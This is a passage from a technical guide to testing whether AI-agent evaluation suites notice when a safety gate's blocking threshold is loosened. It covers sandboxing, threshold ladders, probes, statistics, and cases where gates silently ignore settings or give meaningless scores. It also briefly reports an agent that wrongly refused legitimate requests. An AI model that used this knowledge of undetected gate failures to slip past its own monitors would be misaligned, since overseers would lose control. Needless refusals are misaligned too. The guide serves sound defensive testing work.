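Loosening the threshold to 0.72 changes no logged decision, so the tester can drop that setting. Loosening it to 0.75 would release 6% of the actions that the gate blocks in service, but the suite has no case that this change would affect. The tester therefore knows before running the suite that it cannot detect the change.

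### What published sweeps look like

Several researchers have published sweeps, in which they try a gate at a range of thresholds. None reports a detection limit, because they ran the sweeps to choose or defend a threshold, not to test their evaluation cases. Their results still show what shapes of curve a tester should expect.

Before reading a sweep, the tester has to check which direction is looser. The comparison here includes two gates besides the two above. The gate in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks the planned path of a simulated self-driving car, and the gate in Ootani's *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification* (2026) checks whether a phone's reported location is genuine.

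| Gate | What the score measures | Condition for letting something through | Looser direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POLAR | How fully the agent could undo an action | 0.80 or more | Down |
| AutoAgent0 | Safety and progress of a planned path | 0.43 or more | Down |
| Location gate | Trust in a reported location | 0.70 or more | Down |
| SafeHarbor, similarity | Likeness to a known harmless request | Above 0.65 | Down |
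| SafeHarbor, harm | Estimated probability of harm | Below 0.2 | Up |

SafeHarbor has two thresholds, and a request skips a slower check by a language model only if it satisfies both. To loosen both, a tester would have to raise one and lower the other.

Liu and colleagues measured how many harmful requests skipped the slower check at different settings. The share peaked at 6.25% with the similarity threshold at 0.3, the most lenient value, and was close to zero at 0.7. A tester who loosened this threshold on a similar set of 100 should-block cases could expect about six to skip the check, and the agent might refuse some of those itself. A rule that required a ten-point fall would therefore probably miss the change.

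The effect of loosening the location gate's threshold depends heavily on the starting threshold. Ootani ran the gate on 10,000 synthetic location traces, 6,000 of them fake. The version that only allows or denies gave these results.

| Threshold | Fake traces accepted | Genuine traces denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 1.43% |
| 0.90 | 11.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 let in another 2.3% of the fakes. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80, twice as large a step, let in another 22.3%. One of the six kinds of fake, in which the reported position disagrees with the mobile or Wi-Fi network, had an average score of 0.86, so the larger step probably let in most of that group.

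Denials of genuine users appeared only at the two strict settings, which affects how far gains can hide losses. If all 10,000 traces formed one suite, going from 0.95 to 0.90 would lose about 138 passes and gain about 55, so the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.8 points. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 would lose about 1,340 and gain two, a fall of 13.4 points. (Ootani is the sole author, and real location data may produce a different distribution of scores.)

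The driving sweep is the hardest to interpret because it rests on so few events. *AutoAgent0* reports 0.059 collisions per route at the default threshold of 0.43 and 0.176 at 0.01, an apparent threefold increase, but the sweep covers only 34 routes. Multiplying the published rates by 34 gives these counts.

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes completed successfully | Routes that ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
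| 0.01 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 29 | 2 |
| 0.43 (default) | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 28 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 26 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The threefold increase is a change from two collisions to six. If both settings had the same underlying collision rate and the collisions were independent, the loose setting would get at least six of the eight about one time in seven. The 0.45 setting is another reason for caution, because it is stricter than the default yet had five collisions, nearly as many as the loosest setting.

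Part of this may be chance, and part may arise because the car does something else when the gate rejects a path, and then meets different traffic. The looser gate also intervened more often, rejecting the proposed path in 1.8% of control steps at a threshold of 0.01, compared with 1.1% at 0.43. It can still intervene at 0.01 because any path with a predicted collision in the next few seconds scores 0, so this setting isn't the same as turning the gate off.

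The number of successful routes falls whether the threshold is loosened or tightened from the default. It drops to 24 at the loosest setting and 22 at the strictest, where many cars ran out of time. A tester who saw only the success rate could mistake a tightened threshold for a loosened one.

The scoring formula itself suggests where to put the rungs. If a path passes the basic safety checks in full, its score is

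(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12

where each term runs from 0 to 1. A path that scores 0 on two of the three terms can reach at most 5/12, or about 0.417. The default of 0.43 rejects all such paths. Lowering it to 0.42 would keep that rule intact, while lowering it to 0.40 would break it, so the second rung tests for a different and more serious mistake even though the numbers are close.

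When results are this irregular, a suite may detect a small loosening and miss a larger one. The tester shouldn't report the smaller one as the detection limit until repeated runs have confirmed that the suite detects it. Testing every setting on the ladder exposes the inconsistency, whereas a binary search may skip the setting that reveals it.

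## Running the test step by step

Once the tester has a predicted fall and a ladder of thresholds, the test runs in this order:

1. Copy the system into an isolated environment where its actions have no live effects.
2. Freeze the model, prompts, test cases and checker.
3. Write down the predicted fall and the rule for counting a detection.
4. Run the suite twice with the original threshold.
5. Run it with the gate off.
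6. Run it at each loosened threshold, changing nothing else.
7. In every run, save the score, the gate's decision and the verdict for each case.
8. Restore the original threshold and check that the baseline results return.

### Setting up the copy

The copy needs to be isolated because the test deliberately lets dangerous actions through. With the gate off, an agent may delete files or send a payment, and restoring τ won't undo that. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured the extent of such effects by giving a customer service agent three altered prompts in turn. Restoring the saved prompt brought back the old behaviour, but the altered prompts had already changed the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond the normal variation between runs.

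Every tool that acts on the outside world therefore needs a stand-in that returns a realistic reply and records the call. The copy should hold no live passwords or keys. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a similar set-up for a method in which AI coding agents write another agent's tests and prompt. The work runs in containers (isolated software environments), and the tools return fixed outputs. The test files are read-only, so the coding agent that writes the prompt can't change the tests it has to pass.

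The checker should rely on the record of calls rather than the agent's own account. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) kept a separate record of this kind while testing software that controls agents' access to outside services. In 60 runs, they killed the program partway through and restarted it. Every run ended with a success message, but the record showed that 25 had carried out an action more than once.

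The tester has to freeze the scoring model, the stand-ins and the gate's other settings as well as the agent. Waghmare and Sufi recorded the exact version of their code and hashes, which are short strings that change if anyone edits a file. Hosted models are harder to freeze because a provider may update one without changing its name. It helps to finish all the runs close together, as Yadav did in a single day.

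Each case should also start from the same state, but the routine that resets the system can introduce errors. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, describes a check that looked for a particular issue number in a code repository. The reset routine gave the issue a new number before every run, so no run could pass. A case with that fault fails at every threshold and can't contribute to a fall. The tester can find such cases by giving the checker a correct outcome by hand and checking whether it records a pass.

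### Fixing the prediction and the rules

The written prediction should list the cases expected to flip at each loosened threshold. If no earlier run logged the scores, the tester can get them from the first baseline run, as long as they write the prediction before any loosened run.

The detection rule also needs to be set before anyone sees the results, since someone who has seen them can find a rule that makes them look good. Yadav's plan required the pass rate to fall by more than 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. It also named 5 and 15 points as alternatives, so readers can see which findings depend on the choice. The size of the required fall depends on how much the pass rate varies between identical runs.

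The plan should also specify what happens to cases that don't finish. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a set of checks that software had to pass before release. One run passed in 48 seconds, partly because many of the checks never ran. One group ran neither of its two checks, and another ran six of its eight. The program counted violations only among the checks that produced a result, found none and approved the release. This went on for about two weeks.

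Jeon's repair compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It also added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which stops the release. Jeon recommends testing any such program with an input for which no check runs at all. (This is one engineer's account of an unnamed system, but the fault is easy to reproduce. Waghmare and Sufi found that their own software accepted a record of a supplier change even when the record contained no test cases.)

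In a loosening test, an unfinished case can hide a fall in the score if the checker records a pass because nothing dangerous happened, or create a false one if it records a failure. The tester should count unfinished cases separately, fix the cause and run them again. Software doesn't always report these cases. Wang and Qi found that crashed simulations stayed in their results with an empty transcript and no score, while the benchmark program reported no error.

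### Running the baseline, the ladder and the baseline again

Two baseline runs with the same threshold show how many verdicts change anyway. In a deterministic system none should, so even one changed verdict means the tester has failed to keep something constant. Agents' results, however, do vary between runs. Wang and Qi ran an unchanged agent twice on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each task, and 8% of the tasks had a different outcome.

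The second run also reduces the risk of basing a prediction on a lucky pass. In Yadav's tool-removal experiment, seven of the hand-written airline tasks depended on the missing tool, and three of them had passed in the single baseline run. Yadav later reran all seven tasks three times with the tool in place, and only one task ever passed. The agent had failed all 21 attempts without the tool, so the lower baseline reduced the estimated fall on those tasks from 43 percentage points to 14. A tester with only two baseline runs should predict flips only for cases that passed in both.

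An agent needs at least two runs. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) ran every test three times on the original and on each mutant, and used the majority result.

To turn the gate off, the tester should leave the scoring in place, so that the log still contains a score for every action, and replace the result of the threshold comparison with "allow". Deleting the gate may have the opposite effect, because some systems block an action when no decision arrives. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's set-up, for example, an agent still couldn't use a tool after the rule barring it was deleted, because no other rule permitted its use.

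The next step is to run the evaluation at every threshold on the ladder of thresholds, using the same cases each time. Running the thresholds in random order makes it less likely that a gradual change in a hosted model will be mistaken for an effect of the loosening.

Finally, the tester restores the original settings from a saved copy and reruns the baseline. When Wang and Qi undid a change by restoring a saved prompt, 95% of tasks had the same outcome as before the change, which matched the rate for two runs of the unchanged agent. When they instead hid the old prompt and had a model write a replacement, the rate was between 75% and 90% in three attempts, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks.

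A threshold is much easier to restore than a prompt, but the system may have kept other changes from the test, such as a lockout or a stored decision. If restoring τ doesn't bring back the baseline result, something else changed during the test and may have caused some of the falls on the ladder. The tester has to find that change and repeat the affected runs.

### Confirming that the loosened value took effect

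You can't conclude anything about the suite from a flat result if the gate was still using the old threshold. Reading the value back from the settings file isn't enough to rule this out. Jeon gives an example from LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to language models. Users could set how long the program stored answers, and it read and saved that setting. But it never applied the setting when writing to one of its two stores, so answers there still expired after the default 60 seconds.

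An error of this kind can leave few signs. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, one configuration file caused a tool server to start with the name of a password variable instead of the password, so the outside service refused every call. The agent still called its tools and reported a partly finished task at an ordinary cost, and the record contained no error.

*The OpenGadget3 Code for Cosmological Simulations* (2026) describes a program that won't compile if its configuration contains an option that doesn't exist, which catches misspelt names. The program also checks that values lie in the allowed range. A gate with both checks would reject a misspelt threshold setting or a value of 70 where somebody meant 0.70.

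The tester should have the gate log τ at each comparison and send it fixed scores directly. If the loosened threshold is 0.80, the gate should allow a score of 0.79 and block a score of 0.80. These two results show that the threshold in use is above 0.79 and no higher than 0.80. Both scores are needed because a gate that is off would also allow 0.79. The tester should also run an action whose logged score lies in the band through the whole system, because the fixed scores bypass the scoring model and the agent.

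Rehan calls this kind of check an activation probe. In TDAD, a coding agent rewrites a working prompt to introduce a particular fault, such as skipping identity checks. A probe then tests whether the altered agent behaves differently. The coding agent gets up to five attempts, and if they all fail, Rehan excludes the fault from the mutation score. In the experiments, 87% of the intended faults activated.

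TDAD doesn't count a successful probe as a detection, and a threshold test shouldn't either. The tester chose the probe because it would flip, so adding it to the suite's results would guarantee a detection.

Rehan warns that leaving out faults that never activated may make a test suite look better than it is, because some of them could reflect real blind spots. With a threshold, the tester can usually find out why the probe failed. If the gate ignored the new value, the tester should fix the configuration and run the test again. If no score can fall in the band, the loosened gate is an equivalent mutant and the tester can leave it out. But if the probe works and the suite has no case in the band, the tester must keep the loosening in the results as a miss.

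### Settings that a service ignores or rejects

Many gates send their scoring requests to a language model run by another company. The scores may depend on request settings the tester can't inspect, such as the required format of the answer. Wang and Qi advise testing each setting that matters by sending an input whose answer must change if the setting works.

In August 2026, Wang and Qi found that three settings failed this check on their own platform. The provider rejected requests that combined a compulsory tool call with extended reasoning, and its models rejected any temperature setting. The gateway at Wang and Qi's company accepted requests for a fixed output format, but removed the format and forwarded the rest without a warning. They tested one provider and one gateway, and they note that both change over time.

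A tester can also compare results with a setting applied and with it left out. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with commercial data services in *SilentProbe*. One people-search service returned 28,417 records when they asked for companies with "51,200" employees, its notation for a range of 51 to 200. When they wrote the range as "51-200", the service reported success but ignored the range. It returned 160,884 records, the same number as when they left the range out.

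The tester repeats the unaltered request to measure natural variation, and also sends a valid value to confirm that the setting can affect the result. If another company runs the gate, the tester would send an action whose score lies between the service's default threshold and the test value of the threshold, τ. If the decision is the same with the test value as with no value, the service is probably ignoring τ.

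Li and colleagues also found a way to predict these failures. All 111 bad values produced an error when the service's formal description of its inputs included a limit that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the limit appeared only in text for human readers. (Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests.) Declaring the allowed range of τ in a form that software can check is therefore an easy precaution.

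### Removing what the gate is meant to judge

A gate can apply its threshold correctly to a meaningless score. Suppose a faulty scoring model gives every action 0.75. With τ at 0.70, the gate blocks everything, so all the should-block cases pass. With τ at 0.80, it allows everything, so all the should-block cases fail. The suite has detected the loosening as clearly as possible, even though the score doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. The should-allow cases would expose this fault because they would all fail at baseline, but a scoring fault that affects only one kind of danger is harder to spot.

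Wang and Qi found a real example on their platform, in a gate that used a language model to score training data from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to reward variety and mark down sets in which a few starting tasks supplied most of the examples. For sets built from three starting tasks, the gate gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. It still gave 0.250 after the researchers removed all information about the imbalance from the prompt.

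The recommended test is called "delete the signal". The tester copies a real input, deletes every trace of the property the gate is meant to assess, and runs both versions the same number of times. Substituting a neutral value isn't enough, because the model can still react to it. If the scores don't change, the gate isn't using the property. For a gate that guards against data loss, the tester would remove everything in the description that shows the action deletes live data, and the risk score should drop.

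Wang and Qi's gate worked in some conditions. With six starting tasks instead of three, the average score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. With two larger models, the score changed with the imbalance even when there were only three starting tasks. Nine of the 37 configurations they tried gave the same score at every level of imbalance, and all nine used the smallest model, the one in service.

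Rewording the instructions as a numerical limit fixed the fault. The new wording capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. On matched inputs, the gate's score stayed within this limit in all 30 runs, while the original wording never produced a score that low.

The same gate can work in one configuration and fail in another, so Wang and Qi advise repeating the test whenever the model, prompt or request format changes. For a safety gate, this means checking the score again before reusing the results of an old loosening test.

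### Reporting every case at every setting

Waghmare and Sufi's experiment is a good template for reporting, although it involved no language model. They wrote 43 fixtures, which are scripted test cases, for their access-control software. All 43 passed on the unmodified code. They then disabled five protective mechanisms, one at a time, and ran every fixture again.

| Mechanism disabled | Fixtures that failed (of 43) | Pass rate |
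| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Removal of data fields that a service shouldn't receive | 2 | 95.3% |
| Check that a service is eligible for the request | 15 | 65.1% |
| Refusal of unauthorized requests | 4 | 90.7% |
| Protection against repeating an action after an uncertain result | 3 | 93.0% |
| Memory of completed requests | 2 | 95.3% |

The tests detected all five faults, but some only narrowly. Two of the faults caused only two failures each, so deleting two fixtures could make one of those faults undetectable. A rule requiring a ten-point fall would have missed four of the five. Waghmare and Sufi could count a single new failure as a detection because the fixtures are scripts that give the same result each time. They also confirmed that every failure came from a failed check, not a crash in the test program.

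They kept the result of every fixture on every version of the code, 258 results in all. Two of the faults caused two failures each, and a reader needs the individual results, not just the totals, to see whether both faults broke the same fixtures. The totals do show that at most 26 different fixtures failed, so at least 17 didn't fail under any of the faults. Those fixtures may still be useful, since the five hand-picked faults leave much of the software unchanged.

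A matrix is even more useful for a threshold, because you can predict from each case's score the threshold at which its verdict should change. Here are six invented cases for a gate that normally blocks risk scores of 0.70 or more.

| Case | Correct outcome | Score | τ = 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Gate off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Block | 0.71 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
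| B | Block | 0.74 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | Block | 0.78 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | Allow | 0.73 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E | Block | 0.97 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| F | Block | None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Passes | | | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Raising τ from 0.72 to 0.80 lets the dangerous action in case B go through at 0.75. This shows up only in the rows, because case D starts to pass and keeps the totals the same. Case C passes at 0.80 and with the gate off, although it should fail in both runs based on its score, so the tester has to look up what the gate decided. In case F, the gate never had anything to score.

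The report should include this matrix along with the detection rule, the predicted flips, the versions of the model and code, and the number of cases that didn't finish. Trial runs belong in a separate folder, as in Waghmare and Sufi's study, so that nobody mixes them into the final results.

### Keeping the loosened threshold out of production

The loosened setting may end up in the live system if the test edits a shared settings file, or if a tester merges a working copy without noticing the changed number. Waghmare and Sufi made their changes only inside the running test program, so the original code on disk never changed. A tester can do the same with τ by passing the loosened value to the test program when it starts.

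The live system also needs its own rule about who may loosen a threshold. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes one for software that proposes changes to its own safety policy. A change that tightens the policy may take effect automatically once it passes a fixed set of tests, but a human must approve and merge any change that loosens it. The software compares the current and proposed policies to determine whether a change tightens or loosens the rules, so a proposer can't get a looser rule through by labelling it stricter.

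In the paper's demonstration, the software lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. This change was stricter, since more actions would trigger a notice, and it took effect without human approval. Raising the threshold back to 0.80 would have required human approval.

The rule would also help after a botched loosening test. If a τ of 0.80 reached a live system that should block at 0.70, an automatic process could restore 0.70 at once, because that change tightens the threshold. The check does need a record of which direction is looser for each gate.

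The software can tighten the gate by itself but needs a person to loosen it, so the gate may come to block more and more harmless actions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* tries to limit this by replaying recorded cases under each proposed policy and comparing missed detections and false alarms. The software must also predict the effect of its own proposal, and it closes the proposal if the measured effect doesn't match the prediction. The paper acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests.

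The approval rule should also cover the scoring model, because replacing the model can loosen the gate even if τ stays the same. The team can score the same logged actions with both models and require human approval if the new one would release any action the old one blocked.

Testers can loosen the threshold freely inside an isolated copy with no live access. The record of each change to the live system should include the evidence for it, its predicted and measured effects, and who approved it. The paper's software also links every later decision to the version of the policy in force at the time. If a loosened threshold reaches the live system, the team can find which actions the gate allowed under it.

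## Telling a real fall from noise

The test produces a verdict for each case at each threshold. Before counting a fall as a detection, the tester has to ask how many verdicts would have flipped even if the threshold hadn't changed.

### When every flip is exact

In a deterministic system, none of the fall would be noise. If 18 should-block cases pass at 0.70 and fail at 0.80, the loosening caused all 18 failures, and a rerun would produce the same 18. A single flip is enough to show that the suite reacts to the change. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) makes the same point about language model leaderboards. The gap between two models on one fixed set of questions is just a number, so there is nothing to test statistically.

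The tester needs statistics to make a claim about actions outside the suite, such as that a gate set at 0.80 would miss an extra 15% of dangerous actions. This means treating the 120 should-block cases as a random sample of the dangerous actions the agent might propose, which they rarely are. If a team has just added cases that score slightly above τ to make its suite more sensitive, the fall will be larger in the suite than in live traffic.

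### When identical runs disagree

If the agent, the gate or the checker uses a language model, a case can pass in the baseline run and fail in the loosened run for reasons unrelated to the threshold. For instance, Wang and Qi reran their airline agent without changing it and got a different outcome on 8% of tasks.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which a commercially hosted model ranked ten solutions to a problem, and 100 such requests were sent again unchanged the next day. The ranking differed in 22 cases, although all the technical information returned with the answers was the same. The top choice changed in only about 5% of cases, and the order of a given pair of solutions in about 1.4%. A gate's decision on one action is more like a single comparison than a ranking of ten, so 22% probably overstates how often a gate's decision would change.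 But an agent makes many decisions in a run, and any of them can change the outcome.

In a follow-up experiment, about 80% of the rankings agreed both within a day and between days, so waiting a day made no difference. Server load had a larger effect. On a machine the researchers controlled, the share of repeated requests with a different ranking rose from 1.3% to 10.8% when other requests were running at the same time. A tester who runs the baseline on a quiet server and the loosened version on a busy one is therefore comparing runs with different amounts of noise.

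If nothing has changed between two runs, a case is as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so noise doesn't raise or lower the pass rate on average. This is true only if the tester keeps all the cases. Suppose 100 cases each pass 90% of the time. About 90 pass in the first run, and about nine of those fail in the second. A tester who follows only the cases that passed at baseline will see the pass rate fall from 100% to about 90%, even though the system hasn't changed.

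### Comparing the two runs case by case

Both runs use the same cases, so the tester can compare the two results for each case. In the earlier 200-case example, raising τ from 0.70 to 0.80 gives these counts.

| | Passes at 0.80 | Fails at 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes at 0.70 | 170 | 18 |
| Fails at 0.70 | 4 | 8 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, ignores the 178 cases whose verdict stayed the same. It asks whether the other 22 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction, if losses and gains were equally likely:

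p = 2 × [C(22,18) + C(22,19) + C(22,20) + C(22,21) + C(22,22)] / 2²² ≈ 0.004

where C(22,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 cases out of 22. So chance alone would produce such a split about four times in a thousand. Among the should-block cases, the split is 18 to 0 and p is about 0.000008.

The should-block result is also easier to interpret because loosening never makes a gate block more, so any gain among those cases must be noise. In the whole suite, loosening causes some of the gains, so McNemar's test there shows whether losses outnumber gains, not whether the suite reacted.

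The test has several versions, which can give different results for small falls. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) compares ways of detecting machine-written text, using the exact calculation above when fewer than 25 cases change and an approximation otherwise. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake consider the exact version too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.

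With τ at 0.75, the example has nine losses and two gains. The exact version gives p = 0.065 and the mid-p version gives 0.039, so a tester who uses the customary limit of 0.05 could report either result. The plan therefore has to name the version before the run. (Looking at the should-block cases alone avoids the problem, since nine losses and no gains give p = 0.004 even with the exact version.)

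A suite can also have too few cases in the band for any single comparison to reach significance. If an agent's suite has only five should-block cases there, all five can flip, with no gains, and the exact test still gives a two-sided p of 0.063. Six losses and no gains would give 0.031. A one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, would get below 0.05 with five losses. It is reasonable here because the tester predicted a fall, but only if the plan specifies it.

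Testers also calculate a confidence interval, because a p-value doesn't show how large the fall is. To get one with the paired bootstrap, a program draws 200 cases at random from the suite, allowing repeats and keeping each case's two verdicts together, and calculates the fall in that sample. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the whole suite, the fall is 7 points, with an interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5. For the should-block cases, it is 15 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 21. If the tester ignored that the two runs share their cases and compared 94% with 87% as separate samples, the whole-suite interval would widen to about 1.3 to 12.7.

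As their ceilings suggested, a rule that requires a fall of 10 points would miss the 7-point fall and catch the 15-point one.

Noise weakens the evidence for a fall even when it adds as many gains as losses. Suppose ordinary variation between runs adds five of each across the suite. The fall is still 7 points, but it now comes from 23 losses and 9 gains. The exact p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.02, and the interval widens to about 1.5 to 12.5 points.

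### How many cases a test needs

A tester who has predicted the flips can work out whether the suite is large enough. Kotawala uses the standard formula for paired comparisons. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, the number of cases needed is roughly

N = 7.85 × (share of cases that flip − fall²) / fall²

With τ at 0.80, 11% of the cases flip and the fall is 0.07, so the test needs about 170 cases, and the example has 200. With τ at 0.75, 5.5% flip and the fall is 0.035, so it needs about 345.

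In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half the number of questions given by the formula for separate samples. To work out the size of a paired test, people may take the figure for separate samples from a standard calculator and reduce it for the correlation between the two sets of results. If the calculator reports the number for each group, this method gives half the number needed. In one example, it gave 515 cases when the test needed 1,028. Three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala examined lead to this mistake, including G*Power, a popular free program.

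### Seven faults and two suites

Yadav's experiment with an airline customer service agent best illustrates how noise and small ceilings combine. It uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers under a written policy. (The τ does not refer to a threshold.) Yadav introduced seven faults, one at a time, and ran two suites on each faulty version. One suite had 50 tasks that people had written for the benchmark, and the other had 90 scenarios that a language model had generated from the airline's policy.

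Yadav counted a fall as a detection only if it was more than 10 points and its paired bootstrap interval excluded zero. The table gives the falls in percentage points, with rises shown as negative numbers. It also gives the ceilings where Yadav could trace which cases the fault affects.

| Fault | Hand-written: ceiling | Hand-written: fall | Generated: ceiling | Generated: fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
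| Delete a cancellation rule | 4 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Reverse a condition in the policy | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove the cancellation tool | 6 | −4 | 9 | 8 |
| Rename a tool's input | – | 12 | – | 10 |
| Always transfer to a human | 10 | −2 | 10 | 14 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | – | 14 | 49 | 2 |
| Keep only the last four turns of conversation | – | −8 | – | −4 |

The hand-written suite detected none of the seven faults. The generated suite detected one, the agent that always transferred customers to a human, with an interval of 4 to 26 points.

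Low ceilings explain part of this. Yadav could trace the affected cases for five of the faults, and four of those faults had a ceiling of 10 points or lower on both suites, too low to satisfy the rule. The other obstacle was noise. On the hand-written suite, two faults lowered the pass rate by 12 and 14 points, but both intervals included zero. The intervals on that suite extend about 15 points either way, so even a fall well above the required 10 points could fail the rule.

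Lowering the required fall to 5 points helps only a little. It lets the generated suite also detect the renamed input, whose fall of exactly 10 points narrowly failed the original rule. The missing tool remains undetected because its interval touches zero. With a required fall of 15 points, neither suite detects anything.

The missing tool broke all three passing hand-written tasks that needed it, but total passes rose from 25 to 27, so the other 43 tasks must have gone from 22 passes to 27. In a repeat with a retail agent, Yadav removed a different tool. All six passing tasks that needed it failed, but the total rose from 20 to 21 of 48, so the unaffected tasks gained seven passes. A loosened threshold could go unnoticed in the total in the same way if most of a suite's cases lie outside the band between the old and new thresholds and their verdicts vary from run to run.

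Yadav then compared only the tasks that needed the missing tool. On the seven hand-written airline tasks, the pass rate fell by 43 points, with an interval of 14 to 86. This fall comes from three losses and no gains, for which the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.25. The interval excludes zero because a bootstrap sample shows no fall only if it contains none of the three lost tasks. That happens in 2% of samples, and the interval cuts off 2.5% at each end. With so few tasks, the exact test is safer to rely on.

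Yadav's reruns, which cut the estimated fall to 14 points, support this. The intact agent passed only three of its 21 attempts, all on the same task. The tool was certainly missing and the agent certainly needed it, but most of these tasks were too hard even for the intact agent, so removing the tool couldn't lower its score on them.

The bootstrap can also make a lack of evidence look like certainty. For the reversed condition, only three generated scenarios were relevant. None changed, so every bootstrap sample gave a fall of zero and the interval ran from 0 to 0. But with no flips in three cases, the true flip rate among similar cases could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence, so a tester learns very little from finding two or three unchanged cases in the band.

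Deleting the rule raised the pass rate by 31 points on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved it, the opposite of the intended effect, because the intact agent had been applying the rule too widely and refusing legitimate requests. Loosening a gate also raises the pass rate when it lets through harmless actions that the gate used to block.

This pilot study by one researcher, Yadav, tries one example of each kind of fault and runs each case once per version. The same model plays the agent, the customer and the judge, and Yadav chose the narrower comparisons after seeing the main results. The detection rates could therefore be quite different with another agent, but the ceilings and the arithmetic of the missing tool don't depend on the sample.

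### Repeated runs and majority votes

Running each case several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. If a case passes in 90% of runs, the majority verdict is a pass 97% of the time with three runs and 99% with five. Kahani and Bagherzadeh used the majority of three runs in their study of multi-agent systems.

For should-block cases, the share of runs that passed is a better measure than a majority vote, which can hide the effect of a loosened threshold. Suppose the original gate always stops a dangerous action, while the loosened gate lets it through in 30% of runs. Averaged over many runs, the pass rate for that case falls by 30 points. But the majority of three runs is still a pass 78% of the time, and the majority of nine is a pass 90% of the time, so extra runs make the failure harder to see. A gate that lets an action delete a customer's data in three runs out of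 ten should not pass the case.

Zhu and Zhang advise deciding in advance how many runs to do and how to combine them, and keeping every result. They rule out repeating a run until two results agree, deciding on a majority vote after seeing the verdicts, and dropping results that don't fit. All three let the outcome influence which data count. For example, a tester who reruns only the should-block cases that failed to flip will eventually get some flips from noise.

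Running the same 200 cases three times gives 600 verdicts but still covers only 200 situations, and the three verdicts on one case usually resemble each other. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole cases, keeping all the runs of each case together. Treating Yadav's 21 attempts as 21 separate cases would count three passes as three separate pieces of evidence, although they all came from one task.

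More runs can't reveal an effect that isn't there. Zhu and Zhang ran a simulation based on their first failed experiment, with 500 samples per measurement instead of eight, which would have required 748,000 calls to the model. In 500 simulated trials, the rankings never met the required level of agreement. Many of the solutions had almost identical scores, and in a third of the groups the scores were exactly tied, so there was no order to find. Similarly, a suite with no should-block cases in the band will show no real fall however often the tester runs it.

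### Scoring several loosened thresholds

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts mutation testing to agents whose behavior varies randomly between runs. It adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there is too little data to decide between pass and fail. Suppose an agent must pass a test at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, the agent would need about 200 runs to pass.

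A loosening test also needs to allow for an inconclusive result. If a fall doesn't meet the rule for a real one, the interval around it shows whether the suite's score barely changed or the data were too noisy to tell. An interval of −1 to 2 points rules out any large fall, but one of −10 to 18 leaves open anything from a 10-point rise to an 18-point fall.

Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if, in at least one test scenario, the verdict changes, the pass rate shows a statistically significant change of at least a minimum size, or the agent's outputs follow a different distribution. The mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants.

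Each part of this definition is too broad for testing a threshold. It accepts a change in either direction, but here only a fall in the pass rate should count. It also accepts a change in behaviour that leaves the pass rate the same. A looser gate changes the agent's behaviour as soon as it lets one more action through, whether or not the checker detects the change, and the test is meant to show whether the suite's verdicts change.

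Looking for "at least one" fall also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 50 scenarios separately at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92% when nothing has changed. For suites with many scenarios, Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.01, the next no more than 0.0125, and so on. A tester with five loosened thresholds should apply the same correction to the ladder. In the 200-case example, the should-block cases at 0.75 give the fourth-smallest of the five p-values, 0.004, which is well below the required 0.025.

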